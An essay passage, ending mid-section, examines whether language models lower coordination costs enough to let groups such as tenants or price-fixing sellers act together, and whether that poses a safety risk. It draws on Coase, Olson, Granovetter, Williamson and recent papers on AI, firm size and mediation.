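# Do language models raise the limit on what people can do together, and is that a safety concern?

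## The question and the ideas behind it

Coordination means people adjusting their actions to one another to achieve something together. It takes time, money and attention, because people have to find one another, agree on what to do and check that everyone does it. Economists and political scientists have studied these difficulties since the 1930s, mostly to explain why firms exist and why some groups organise while others, with just as much at stake, do not. The subject matters more now because much of the work of organising people is reading, writing and talking, which large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can help with. If that work becomes much easier, groups that have never managed to act together may begin to. The question is whether they will, and whether that would be a safety concern even where nobody means any harm.

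### Tenants and sellers

Several thousand households might rent from the same landlord, in dozens of buildings across a city, and have plenty to complain about. *Law, Political Economy, and Organizing for Tenant Power* (Zane, 2026) gives neglected maintenance, unaffordable rents and unfair courts as the motives that lead tenants to organise. Together, the households could do a good deal about such problems. *Tenant Union Law* (Baltz, 2024) describes unions that run rent strikes, make landlords bargain collectively and sometimes take control of buildings.

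Tenants who share a landlord usually don't act together. Those in one building don't know that the building across town has the same owner, who may hold each property through a separate company. Nobody has time to find the other tenants, hear what each of them wants (one wants the roof fixed, another a rent freeze, a third mainly wants no trouble), work out a demand that most could accept, and keep track of who has agreed to what.

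In New York, a search tool that doesn't use a language model has already removed part of this obstacle. Who Owns What, built by the nonprofit JustFix, combines city records on more than 200,000 properties and shows which buildings share an owner. Tenant advocates used to work this out by hand from building registrations and financial documents. *Tech Tools Help Tenants Push Back Against Problematic Landlords* (Shelterforce, 2025) describes an organiser who was looking into repairs in one building and discovered through the tool that its owner controlled dozens more, where tenants had similar problems. The tenants formed an association across the buildings and got the attention of the state attorney general. The landlord, Ink Property Group, had bought 32 buildings between 2014 and 2019, according to NBC New York. Under the settlement, Ink had to pay $1.75 million to preserve affordable housing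 and $400,000 in restitution (CBS News, *New York City landlord group Ink forced to pay nearly $2M*).

One case can't establish that the tool changed the outcome, and JustFix's co-director claims only that it tends to act as an early catalyst. Still, the tenants had their grievances before anyone ran the search, but they didn't know who else shared them.

A search tool only helps with finding people. A language model could in principle also ask each tenant in her own language what is wrong, sort thousands of replies, draft a common demand, send it round and record the objections.

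Sellers can be in the same position as the tenants. If several thousand independent plumbers in a large region all raised their prices together, each would earn more. Most countries forbid such agreements, but the difficulty of arranging them has also helped prevent them. Adam Smith saw this in 1776. He observed that trades with few members combine most readily, that townspeople "can easily combine together", and that country people, "dispersed in distant places", cannot. The economist Mancur Olson (2008), who collects these passages in *collective action*, an entry in an economics dictionary, adds that the poor transport and communications of Smith's day were presumably part of the reason. A language model could do everything for the plumbers that it did for the tenants, and the messages would look much alike.

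### What it costs to make an arrangement

The standard account of these costs comes from the economist Ronald Coase. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist if prices already coordinate production, and answered that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices, then negotiate and conclude a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow directions, within limits, in return for pay. The firm grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying it out on the open market. Other things being equal, firms therefore get bigger when organising transactions inside them becomes cheaper.

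In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) considered a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbouring farmer's crops. He argued that if bargaining were free, the two would reach the same use of the land whichever of them the law favoured. Economists had until then taken it for granted, according to Econlib's *Ronald H. Coase*, that the government should stop the rancher or at least tax him. Suppose the cattle do $100 of damage and a fence costs $60. The rancher builds the fence if he is liable, and the farmer pays for it if he isn't. The fence is built in both cases, and the law determines only who bears the $60.

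Coase's larger point was about what happens when bargaining has costs, as it does in practice. People who want a deal must find someone to deal with, state their terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. In his introduction to *The Firm, the Market, and the Law* (1988), a collection of his papers, Coase adopted a shorter list from the economist Carl Dahlman, which comes down to search, bargaining and enforcement. Economists call these transaction costs. The same three arise in groups that trade nothing, like the tenants, and the broader term is "coordination costs". Two neighbours can usually bear them, but several thousand people often can't. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), an economic model of firms that automate jobs, notes that Coase accepted that private bargaining breaks down when many people are involved.

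### Why a shared interest is not enough

Even if the tenants could find one another and agree without any effort or expense, many of them might still do nothing. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) disputed the assumption, common at the time, that people with a shared interest will naturally act on it. He argued that self-interested people in a large group will not do so unless someone coerces them or offers each of them a separate reward for taking part.

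In an invented example, a successful campaign would save each of 5,000 tenants $600 a year, and the campaign costs $60,000. Together the tenants would gain $3 million in the first year, and $12 each would cover the cost. But a tenant who keeps her $12 still gets the $600 if the others pay, and if they don't, her $12 would achieve nothing. Each tenant is therefore better off as a free rider, someone who takes the benefit and leaves the cost to others, so the campaign never starts.

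In Olson's terms, a member who receives a fraction F of the group's total gain V will pay the whole cost C only if F × V is greater than C. Here F × V is $600 and C is $60,000.

Olson gave three reasons why large groups do worse than small ones. As a group grows, each member's share of the gain shrinks. It also becomes less likely that any member, or any handful of members, gains enough to carry the burden for the rest. And the costs of organising rise, by which he meant communication, bargaining, and the expense of setting up, staffing and maintaining an organisation. Cheaper communication acts directly on the organising costs and leaves each member's share where it was. But look at the inequality again. If software cut the bill from $60,000 to $500, one sufficiently annoyed tenant would come out ahead by running the campaign herself, and it would no longer matter that the other 4,999 were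 free-riding. (A rent strike is different. Other people have to withhold their own rent and risk eviction, and cheap messages don't pay for that.)

When a critic suggested a remedy like a conditional pledge, in which everyone promises to pay if nearly everyone else does, Olson thought it would fail. If the pledge can take effect without everyone signing, one signature almost never decides the outcome, so people have little reason to sign. If everyone must sign, each person can hold out for a bribe. Olson held that collusion among rivals usually requires all of them to join, so sellers who want to fix a price are prone to this second problem.

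On his account, selective incentives do work. These are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. Unions have made membership a condition of employment, and professional associations offer their members insurance and referrals. But *The Free Rider Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that large numbers of near-strangers often do act collectively, which suggests that people sometimes have motives other than self-interest.

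### Coordination problems and cooperation problems

Game theorists distinguish pure coordination problems from other obstacles to acting together, and the distinction matters for what language models might do. Choosing which side of the road to drive on is a pure coordination problem. Drivers don't much care which side it is, as long as everyone picks the same one. Once they know the rule, they have no reason to break it, so information is enough to solve the problem.

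A cooperation problem is one in which each person gains by defecting, whatever the others do. In the encyclopedia's example, I have a car, you have $5,000, and each of us would rather have what the other has. But I would do even better to keep the car and get your money too, and you have the same incentive. If nothing binds us to the trade, we both keep what we have. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and free-riding is the same problem with many players. Talking doesn't solve it. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, every firm gains by automating, although all would do better to hold back. The problem remains even when negotiation costs nothing, because no agreement is stable without enforcement.

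Most real undertakings mix the two. David Hume remarked in 1739–40 that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand cannot, because it is hard for so many "to concert so complicated a design" and because "each seeks a pretext to free himself of the trouble and expence". The proportions vary a great deal. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) point out in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* that in many everyday cases, such as sharing documentation or unblocking a colleague, helping takes the helper almost no effort and benefits the group substantially.

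Enforcement can turn a cooperation problem into a coordination problem. When citizens vote on whether everyone must pay for cleaner air, nobody can vote for the clean air and skip the payment, so they need only agree that they want it. A tool that makes it easier to talk should therefore help most where people already want to go along with one another. To hold plumbers to a common price, it would have to do more, such as making it easier to detect and punish those who charge less.

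### What a language model adds

Developers build a language model by training a program on a very large amount of text to predict how a passage continues, then training it further to follow instructions. Many current models can also search, send messages and work with databases. A "broadly capable" model can do a wide range of tasks without being built for each one.

Earlier software for organising people was narrow. Who Owns What covers only New York City, and the Tenant Power Toolkit, which helps tenants answer eviction notices, works only in California. JustFix also had a tool for petitioning the housing court about repairs, but it became useless in mid-2021 when the court brought back a filing fee and required a notary for every filing. A general model could not have removed the notary requirement, but it can at least start on another city's rules without a programmer. Tenants have begun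 to use these models. In *AI & tenancy advice*, written for an Australian tenants' organisation, Ross (2026) describes people using ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude and Gemini to break down complex material and produce professional-sounding documents, and asks whether the tools are a help or a hidden risk.

Skill with language also matters because people don't hold their positions in a form that a computer can add up. A questionnaire can count how many tenants tick "repairs", but it won't reveal that one family's complaint about damp and another's about a child's asthma are the same complaint. *LLMs as Trusted Mediators* makes this point about an older family of mediation protocols, which work on well-defined mathematical functions and can't handle the context-dependent reasoning of a real negotiation. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* outlines how a language model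 might instead interview between 3 and 300 people in private, map where they agree and disagree, propose a next step, and revise the proposal until it has broad backing.

Economists have begun to put this in Coase's terms. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents that act on a person's behalf to cut the costs of search, communication and contracting. They also expect new frictions, such as congestion, and leave the net effect on welfare open. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) draws on Coase's 1937 work to argue that the boundary between firm and market moves if software automates search, contracting and monitoring. Obadia (2026) makes the strongest claim, writing in a research programme's founding document that AI is already "collapsing" these costs.

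### The argument for concern

Put together, these ideas yield an argument with five premises.

1. **Coordination costs bound what people can do together.** At present costs, any given group has some largest or most complex joint action that it could carry out, which one can call its coordination ceiling.
2. **Language models lower those costs enough to move the bound.** A saving of time is not sufficient. It has to fall on whatever is actually stopping the group.
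3. **Those costs are the main thing holding back some harmful joint actions.** The plumbers' common price may be one. Forethought, which on the whole favours building carefully chosen coordination tools, warns that they could also serve crime rings and coup plots.
4. **Such harm can occur without malign intent, so safeguards aimed at bad intent miss it.** Malign intent is the aim of causing harm. The plumbers want to pay their mortgages, and a request for help in writing to fellow plumbers looks like ordinary business. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* describes a more general version, in which competition wears away what people value "even without any single bad actor".
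5. **Counter-coordination does not grow fast enough to offset it.** Counter-coordination is the organised response of the people whom another group's coordination harms or threatens. The plumbers' customers have language models too, and Forethought expects such tools to help the rest of society organise against abuses. But Olson found no major country in which most consumers belong to an organisation that works mainly for them, and the director of the national Tenant Union Federation told Shelterforce that landlords are ahead of tenants in using technology.

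Someone can accept that language models raise the limit on joint action and welcome it, as the New York tenants might. It is a worry only if the difficulty of organising was also holding back harmful actions. If the people behind those actions always meant harm, this would be a familiar worry about misuse, and developers could keep looking for bad intent. If the people harmed could organise as quickly as those harming them, the trouble might be real but brief. The argument also depends on the words "enough", "mainly" and "fast enough", which are claims about amounts. A striking anecdote on either side, including the Ink case, does little to settle them.

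## What limits the size of coordinated action

Premise 1 is that every group has a coordination ceiling, the largest or most complex joint action it could carry out with the tools, money and rules it has now. A change in any of these may move the ceiling.

A tool can improve a group's average performance without raising the limit on what it can do. Suppose a tenants' association starts using a language model to write its agendas and minutes, and every meeting gets shorter and better. The biggest thing the association could do is still a rent strike, and the number of households that can join one still depends on how many evictions the strike fund can pay to fight. A tool can also raise the limit for a few groups while leaving most unchanged. Most New York tenants have probably never opened Who Owns What, so their meetings are no better for it, but it may have made an association across dozens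 of buildings feasible for the few who did.

The ceiling also differs from what groups choose to do. The residents of a quiet street could probably organise a blockade of the road, but they never want to. A record of what groups have done therefore gives only a lower bound on the ceiling. We learn more from attempts near the ceiling, such as the largest campaign that held together and the slightly larger one that people wanted and tried but couldn't sustain.

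A single number can't describe the limit, because joint actions differ in how many people take part, how complex the plan is and how fast it has to happen. A group can often get more of one by giving up some of another. A boycott can include a million people because the plan is simple and they don't all have to start at the same time. A surgical team of perhaps eight people can complete hundreds of interdependent steps in an afternoon. Speed can be the limit even when there are enough people and the plan is workable, since 5,000 tenants who could agree on a demand within a year can't do it in a week. A language model that read all their replies overnight would help them agree sooner, but it wouldn't make more households willing to risk eviction.

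### A model of group size

The number of people is the easiest of these to model. Suppose each of n members adds value v, and each pair of members costs c to keep coordinated. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which for large groups is close to n²/2, so the group's net value is roughly

vn − cn²/2.

Suppose each new member of a group adds value v and has to coordinate with everyone already there, at a cost of c per person. In a group of n people, adding one more then costs about cn. The group gains by growing until that cost equals v, at n = v/c, where its net value is v²/(2c). If v is $100 and c is $1, the best size is 100 people and the net value is $5,000. A tool that halves c doubles both, to 200 people and $10,000.

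A group can grow past the best size, v/c, and still have a net gain until it reaches the ceiling in this model, n = 2v/c, where costs cancel the whole gain. In the example, the ceiling is 200 people before the tool arrives. Like the best size, it doubles when c halves.

Now suppose that reading, writing and talking make up 80% of c, and that a language model can't reduce the rest, such as the time people need to trust one another. Halving the language work would reduce c to 60% of its old level and let the group grow by two-thirds. Even eliminating the language work would only reduce c to a fifth, so the group could grow at most fivefold. The 80% is invented, but any part of c that the model can't reduce would limit the group's growth in the same way.

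Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, applies the same logic to managers. Each worker takes up some fraction of a manager's time, and AI reduces that fraction towards a floor that represents consequential decisions that still need a person. A manager who spends a tenth of her time on each worker can supervise ten. If the floor is a fiftieth, she can supervise at most fifty with AI, and the team could grow without limit only if the floor were zero. Farach assumes the floors rather than measuring them, so we can't use the model to work out how far a real firm is from its limit.

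The fivefold figure depends on how fast costs rise with size. If they rose with n^1.5 instead of n², cutting c to a fifth would let the group grow twenty-five-fold. If they rose with n³, the group would only slightly more than double. The n² form assumes that everyone has to deal with everyone else, which is about right for eight people drafting a contract but wrong for a boycott, where people only need to hear one message. The result also depends on how value rises with size. If each member is worth more the more members there are, as with users of a telephone network, value can rise faster than cost, and then no best size exists.

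The calculation also finds the size that maximises the group's total, which is the size an owner would choose. If members split the proceeds equally, each gets v − cn/2, which falls as more people join. A group whose members vote on admissions would therefore stay well below its ceiling, and easier coordination might do little to persuade them to admit more people.

### How hierarchy avoids the cost of pairs

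In large groups, the number of communication links rarely grows with the square of the group's size, because most members never talk to one another. A hundred workers form 4,950 possible pairs. If they are split into ten teams of ten, each with a manager, and one head oversees the managers, the organisation needs only 110 reporting lines, 100 from workers to managers and ten from managers to the head.

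Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, similarly compare n(n − 1) links without a centre, counting each direction separately, with n links to a headquarters. They add that a headquarters is better able to enforce agreements because it can shut a defector out of the whole network, whereas a single partner can only withhold what she owns.

An organisation built from teams of ten never needs more than about 1.11 reporting lines per worker, whatever its size. Costs then grow in proportion to the number of people, so the simple model no longer sets a limit on size: if the hundredth worker is worth hiring, so is the millionth. But firms do stop growing, so hierarchy itself must add costs that the model leaves out.

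The economist Oliver Williamson thought that organisations lose control as they add levels of hierarchy. *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) draws on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and pictures along a chain. In one experiment, eighteen people each copied the previous drawing, starting from an owl, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. In a firm, orders travel down a similar chain and reports travel up it. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) restates the model that Williamson built on this idea. If a subordinate carries out a fraction *a* of what a superior intends, and nobody corrects the errors, the head of an organisation with n levels controls a fraction a^(n−1) of what happens at the bottom.

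If each handover preserves 90% of the head's intentions, 53% survive the six handovers in a seven-level organization, compared with 94% if each handover preserves 99%. The head could cut handovers by giving each manager more people, but managers would then have less time for each person, and more would go wrong within teams. Williamson held that control loss occurs even when subordinates want exactly what their superiors want, and gets worse when they don't.

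In this model, small changes in fidelity greatly change how large an organisation can grow. Suppose a worker who does precisely what the head intends produces twice what she costs, including management. The organisation then breaks even when the head's control falls to 50%. With 90% fidelity per handover and teams of ten, that allows six handovers and a million workers, which is at least a believable size for a very large company. *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* (Canbäck, 2004) reports that no American business at the time had more than a million employees or more than ten levels. With 99% fidelity per handover, an organisation with ten handovers would employ ten billion people, more than exist, and the head would still have 90% control. If language models improved fidelity that much, some other limit would replace garbled messages as the binding constraint (the one limit that, if relaxed,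 would let the action go ahead).

All this assumes that every handover loses the same share and that nobody catches the errors. Real managers catch some errors by visiting the shop floor and asking two people for the same figure. The economists Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued that the limit depends on how supervision works, and that it disappears if workers can't tell when someone is watching. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this and go further than Williamson, claiming that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. Control collapsed suddenly in eight of ten runs of their simulation. But it never collapsed in their earlier version, where the quality of a report fell only in proportion to the quality of the request for it. The collapses appeared after they made bad requests do disproportionate damage, so the result depends largely on that choice.

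### Do language models lose less on the way?

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, ran an experiment close to Bartlett's on language models. Each model in a chain received a brief containing twelve facts, rewrote it and passed on only its own version. After six rewrites, a strong model had kept at least 97.3% of the facts in all five message formats. A small model had kept between 61% and 82%, equivalent to roughly 92% to 97% per rewrite. In most formats, the strong model's small losses came almost entirely in the first rewrite, so they didn't compound as they do in Williamson's formula.

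This helps when a message has to pass down six levels unchanged, but managers also have to condense, interpret and leave things out. If ten managers each forwarded every word from ten workers, the head would have to read everything. Zeng attributes the steep losses in other studies to stages that have to transform what they receive, and cites one in which accuracy on delegated tasks fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. Faithful copying also preserves mistakes. When Zeng inserted a wrong name into the small model's messages, it remained at the end of 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format.

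*Lost Before Translation* (2026) compared original texts with versions produced by 100 successive rounds of AI rewriting, and describes the process as a filter on information. Human readers may not notice what it has removed, or may prefer the result. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly tested chains of translation, found that longer chains distort text more and that tighter instructions reduce the distortion.

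A language model might help more by removing handovers than by improving them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that current models can take in hundreds of pages at once, up to a couple of thousand. A head could have one such model summarize a hundred workers' reports together, so the information would be condensed once instead of twice. The summary could still leave out something important, but there would be fewer stages at which it could be lost.

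*The Headless Firm* (2026) applies Williamson's framework to both effects. If AI improves transmission and also lets each manager supervise more people, larger firms become possible. But the paper cautions that Williamson's model treats the knowledge built into a firm's processes as stable. A firm must keep rewriting its systems if that knowledge keeps changing, and the paper argues that the cost of doing so grows faster than the firm does. It therefore predicts larger firms in fields like logistics and routine manufacturing, but not where knowledge goes out of date quickly. The prediction depends on this rising cost, which the paper calls a "complexity wall" and which is as much an assumption as Farach's floor.

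### Would AI remove the brake on large organisations?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI risk, makes a much bolder claim in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Dai observes that many industries reward size. Large firms spread fixed costs over more output, benefit from network effects, and can supply their own divisions at cost, where separate monopolies would charge each other a markup. But the costs of coordinating people grow faster than their number, so companies stop growing when the added cost of coordination matches the added benefit of size.

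Dai argues that AGI would remove most of what limits the size of companies. In a company where every worker is an AI that tries to do what the chief executive wants, no worker shirks, hides information to get a better deal or plays politics, so the company doesn't have to pay auditors to catch this behavior. Such companies could grow much larger than today's. Dai thinks some countries might put all their productive resources under one such system, and that countries unwilling to do the same could fall behind.

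Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found the argument compelling if AI systems reach human level and reliably do what their overseers intend. He doubted it would hold if AI takes the form of a collection of specialised services, since their aims could conflict. He also expected competition law to keep restraining companies, so he worried more about governments that their citizens no longer control.

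They disagreed mainly about what makes large organisations inefficient. Almost every inefficiency on Dai's list comes from people wanting different things. In Shah's experience of large companies, the plan was too big and complicated to understand, and explaining it would take a lot of effort even if the workers were perfectly loyal. Dai replied that a company of loyal workers could run its divisions almost as separate firms and step in only where joint action is worthwhile. Shah came to agree that conflicting aims are the larger problem, though Dai kept some doubts.

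Williamson's model supports Shah's original worry, because control loss occurs in it even without any conflict of aims. Zeng's results support Dai's conclusion, since strong models can evidently pass detailed instructions along without much loss. Neither shows how much of a real company's inefficiency comes from disloyalty and how much from complexity, and Dai's conclusion holds only if disloyalty accounts for a very large share.

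The argument also concerns organisations in which AI has replaced the people. A chief executive with a million obedient AI workers no longer needs a million people, but she hasn't raised the limit on what they can do together. Replacing them is a different kind of change, with different dangers. In a firm that still employs people, a language model can carry messages between employees, but it doesn't change their aims.

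### Hayek's case for local decisions

Friedrich Hayek gave another reason why size has limits. In a 1945 essay, he argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the knowledge needed is spread among millions of people and much of it is hard to put into words. For example, a shopkeeper knows which customer will buy the last of the ice cream, but a planning board would find out too late to use that information. Hayek concluded that people with this local knowledge should make the decisions.

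Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask whether AI overturns this. They see two ways in which it might. AI can turn tacit local knowledge into data that travels, and it lets a central office process far more of that data. Their model has a headquarters and N local managers, each running an asset such as a café. Joint direction multiplies the return on a manager's effort by λ. The share of the ordinary return that she could earn without headquarters is α. Headquarters can handle only K of the N assets. In the symmetrical case, central ownership is sure to be more efficient when

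λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose there are 100 cafés whose managers could each earn a fifth of the return alone. If headquarters can keep track of only ten, central ownership is guaranteed to win only if joint direction multiplies returns more than twelvefold, which is hard to imagine for cafés. With the same cafés, if headquarters can keep track of all 100, a gain of just over 20% is enough. Central ownership might also win below these thresholds, because exceeding them is sufficient but not necessary.

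At an earlier stage of the model, managers whose knowledge can't leave their heads should own their cafés, however much information headquarters can process, because ownership gives them a reason to put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes. The case for centralisation therefore requires both that managers' knowledge can be transferred and that headquarters can process it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume AI that can do all human cognitive work, which is far more than drafting and summarising. They also list reasons for decisions to stay local, including rare situations with little data, laws that require human oversight, and delay (a signal takes minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to act on its own). Headquarters' knowledge could also flow outwards and make independent managers more capable. They still expect much more centralisation overall.

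People are not always willing to share what they know, even when they could. A shop's till sends sales data to headquarters whether or not the manager likes it. But headquarters learns what she knows about which supplier bends the rules, or how hard her staff could work, only if she records it, and she may have good reasons not to. Dai makes the same point about people with different aims, who often can't just ask one another for the truth. A language model that summarises records better doesn't give the manager a reason to be candid in them.

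### Telegraph, railways and the internet

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in his December 2025 essay *Balance of Power* that two things once kept power from concentrating. Large organisations suffered from diseconomies of scale, meaning they became less efficient as they grew, and their techniques spread to rivals. He argued that automation weakens the diseconomies of scale.

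There is reasonable evidence that diseconomies of scale exist. Canbäck, in *Limits of Firm Size*, quotes the economist George Stigler, who pointed out that if size were a great advantage, small companies would soon disappear, and they haven't. In a later test on 784 American manufacturers with sales above $500 million, Canbäck found that bureaucratic failings increase with size and reduce growth and profitability, while economies of scale have the opposite effect, so each partly hides the other. But the test is weakest on distorted communication, the mechanism that matters most here. Canbäck measured it by the number of levels in a firm, and its estimated effect on growth was statistically insignificant and had the wrong sign. Demotivated staff and insulated executives may hold large firms back more than distorted communication does, and language models can do less about those problems.

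Evidence that easier communication makes organisations bigger is more mixed. The business historian Alfred Chandler credited the railways and the telegraph with making the first large managerial firms possible. But railways both helped managers run distant operations, which lowers c in the simple model, and opened national markets, which raises v. Either change would lead to bigger firms. Canbäck cites studies showing that concentration in American manufacturing changed little or declined over much of the twentieth century, even as firms acquired telephones and then computers.

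Retailing since the 1980s fits Buterin's account better. In that decade the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields built a system at headquarters that sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest firms' share of American retailing rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. Across the private sector, the equivalent share has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown larger, but mainly in sales rather than headcount. They coordinate more shops and products without necessarily coordinating more people, so even this evidence is more about how complex a plan can be than how large a group can be.

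Farach cites work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that information technology tends to decentralise firms while communication technology centralises them. Language models plausibly do both, since they can answer a worker's question so that she doesn't have to ask her boss, and can also write the boss a report on what she did. Farach also cites a study of more than 3,100 American public firms, which had fewer management layers after they adopted AI. That would be expected if each manager can supervise more people, but it doesn't show that the firms could take on anything larger. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which the best number of workers per manager can shrink at first as automation advances, and grow only later.

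Firm size is also an imperfect guide to the limit on coordinated action. As Coase explained, firms grow when internal organisation becomes cheaper and shrink when dealing with outsiders becomes cheaper. *Cores and Seams*, a blog post on AI and cryptocurrency, points out that AI lowers both costs, so average firm size could go either way. It suggests that the internet produced giant companies and one-person businesses but left fewer mid-sized firms, though it offers no data for this. Whether firms grow or shrink, people could be carrying out larger joint projects, since a thousand small contractors who build an airport together have coordinated just as much as a thousand employees.

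The evidence suggests that coordination costs help set the limit on the size of coordinated action, and that this limit has sometimes moved when those costs fell. How far it moves can't be reliably estimated from this evidence, almost all of which comes from firms. Walmart could pay for a satellite network, instruct its managers to follow the plan and dismiss those who didn't. A tenants' association or a group of several thousand independent plumbers has no such powers. The limit for groups like these depends on whether members can find one another, agree without anyone giving orders, and trust each other to keep the agreement.

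## Finding partners and reaching agreement with language models

Before several thousand tenants or plumbers can act together, they have to find out who shares their aim, learn whether the others would join, turn many opinions into one proposal and settle the terms. Premise 2 holds only if language models make it easier to do whichever of these tasks is stopping the group.

### Discovering who shares an aim

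Search engines and forms find people by the words they have published or the boxes they have ticked, so they don't help much when people describe a common aim in completely different ways. Suppose a parent writes on a forum about a near miss with a lorry outside the school, a shopkeeper complains that through traffic blocks his deliveries, and a cyclist asks for a quieter route to work. All three might support closing the street to through traffic in the mornings, though none of them has proposed it.

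A language model could read each person's account, ask about anything unclear, and work out what changes would satisfy them. It could then compare what people want rather than how they phrased it, and tell each of them just enough about the others to decide whether to get in touch. Forethought calls a version of this that runs all the time "background networking". A program would build a private profile of each person's wishes from posts, emails and chats, and add it to a searchable registry. People would then hear about promising contacts without looking for them. Forethought thinks current models could already do the matching, and that privacy is the harder problem. It also expects a slow start, because there are few matches to find when the registry has few members.

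Shahidi and colleagues expect easier search with AI agents to save people time and also make some undertakings worth attempting that nobody would have tried before. This comes close to saying that the limit on what people can do together will rise. Their most developed example is a matching procedure called deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each worker applies to her favourite employer. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants so far and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. This continues until no rejected worker has anywhere left to apply. At the end, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they have.

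The matching procedure requires a ranking from everyone, and hardly anyone can rank a thousand jobs. Most matching platforms therefore recommend much the same "best" options to everybody, and many people end up unmatched. A language model could produce the ranking from a worker's one-paragraph description of what she wants. It could also point out preferences that people hadn't noticed they had, such as a house buyer's tendency to choose homes near parks.

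Shahidi and colleagues warn that small errors matter more when preferences have many dimensions. Someone selling a house mostly weighs price against speed, but a buyer may care about dozens of things. Joining a campaign is probably more like buying. A campaign's value can also depend on how many people join. A rent strike that needs 500 households may be worth very little with 400, whereas a good match between a worker and an employer is useful even if everyone else's match fails.

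In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers tested how well AI agents search a simulated market where agents for customers dealt with agents for businesses. The best models came close to the best possible outcome when given ideal search results. Their performance fell sharply as the market grew, and they all strongly favoured the first offer they received, so the speed of a reply mattered far more than the quality of the offer. The experiment shows that an agent able to read thousands of options may not compare them. It doesn't show that language models raise the limit on what groups can do, because each purchase involved only one customer and one business.

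### Learning who else would join

People may know that they share a grievance without knowing whether the others would act on it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed this situation in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must already be acting before she joins. In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square where a riot could start, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 then joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

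If the threshold of 1 is changed to 2, the person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a single rioter. The number of rioters falls from 100 to one, while the average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. Someone watching would probably conclude that the second crowd was much more peaceful, even though the two are almost identical.

Everyone in the second crowd would act if the other 99 did. They hold back because they can see only who has already acted, not who would act if others joined in. A trusted intermediary could collect that information by asking each person privately, "How many others would have to take part before you did?" It could then find the largest group whose members would all act if the rest of the group did, and tell them all at the same moment that enough others are willing. In the second crowd, that group is all 100 people.

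The intermediary would only have to bring together the person with threshold 0 and the two people with threshold 2. Each of the three would then have enough company to start. The person with threshold 3 would see them and join, and the rest would follow as they did in the first crowd.

Privacy matters here because the first people to sign an open petition take the most risk. If too few people would join, the intermediary can withhold the names so that nobody learns who was willing. Shahidi and colleagues describe a similar use of AI agents in hiring. A job applicant may not want to ask about maternity leave because the employer could learn something from the question. If both sides commit in advance to having their agents ask every legally permitted question, the employer learns nothing from being asked. Employees could similarly agree to have their agents answer a routine question about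 joining a union.

A form is enough to collect conditions that are only numbers. Crowdfunding sites, for example, have collected conditional pledges for years, charging backers only if a project reaches its target. But a tenant might be willing to withhold rent only if most of her building does, the family upstairs joins in, and someone can tell her what would happen to her housing benefit. A language model could draw out these conditions in conversation and write them in a format that ordinary software can check. The software could then look for a group of tenants whose conditions are all met. If the closest workable group is 20 households short, the model could ask those who nearly qualified what would change their minds.

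Conditional commitments help people who want to act once enough others do, but they don't remove the temptation to free-ride. A plumber might honestly say that she would raise her prices if 80% of her competitors did, then find that she earns more by undercutting them. The tenants would also need to trust whoever runs the intermediary, particularly if it could be working for the landlord.

In Granovetter's model, an intermediary raises the number of people who can act together from one to 100 without changing what anyone wants. This is the clearest theoretical reason to expect a higher limit on what people can do together. But evidence from real groups is lacking, because the deliberation trials described below asked people for their opinions, not for commitments to act if others did.

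### Combining many views into a proposal

A poll counts answers to questions that its organiser thought to ask. Pol.is, an online consultation tool, lets participants write short statements and vote on one another's. Software then groups people who vote alike and shows where the groups agree. It can do this for very large numbers of people, but it can't draft a position that nobody has put forward. If half of a neighbourhood wants a street closed and the other half wants it open, Pol.is can show the split, while a language model can read the reasons people gave and propose closing the street only during school hours.

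The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler and others at Google DeepMind built it to find common ground in small groups. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Each participant writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32. Another model predicts how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The system then shows the group the winning draft, or a few of the leading ones.

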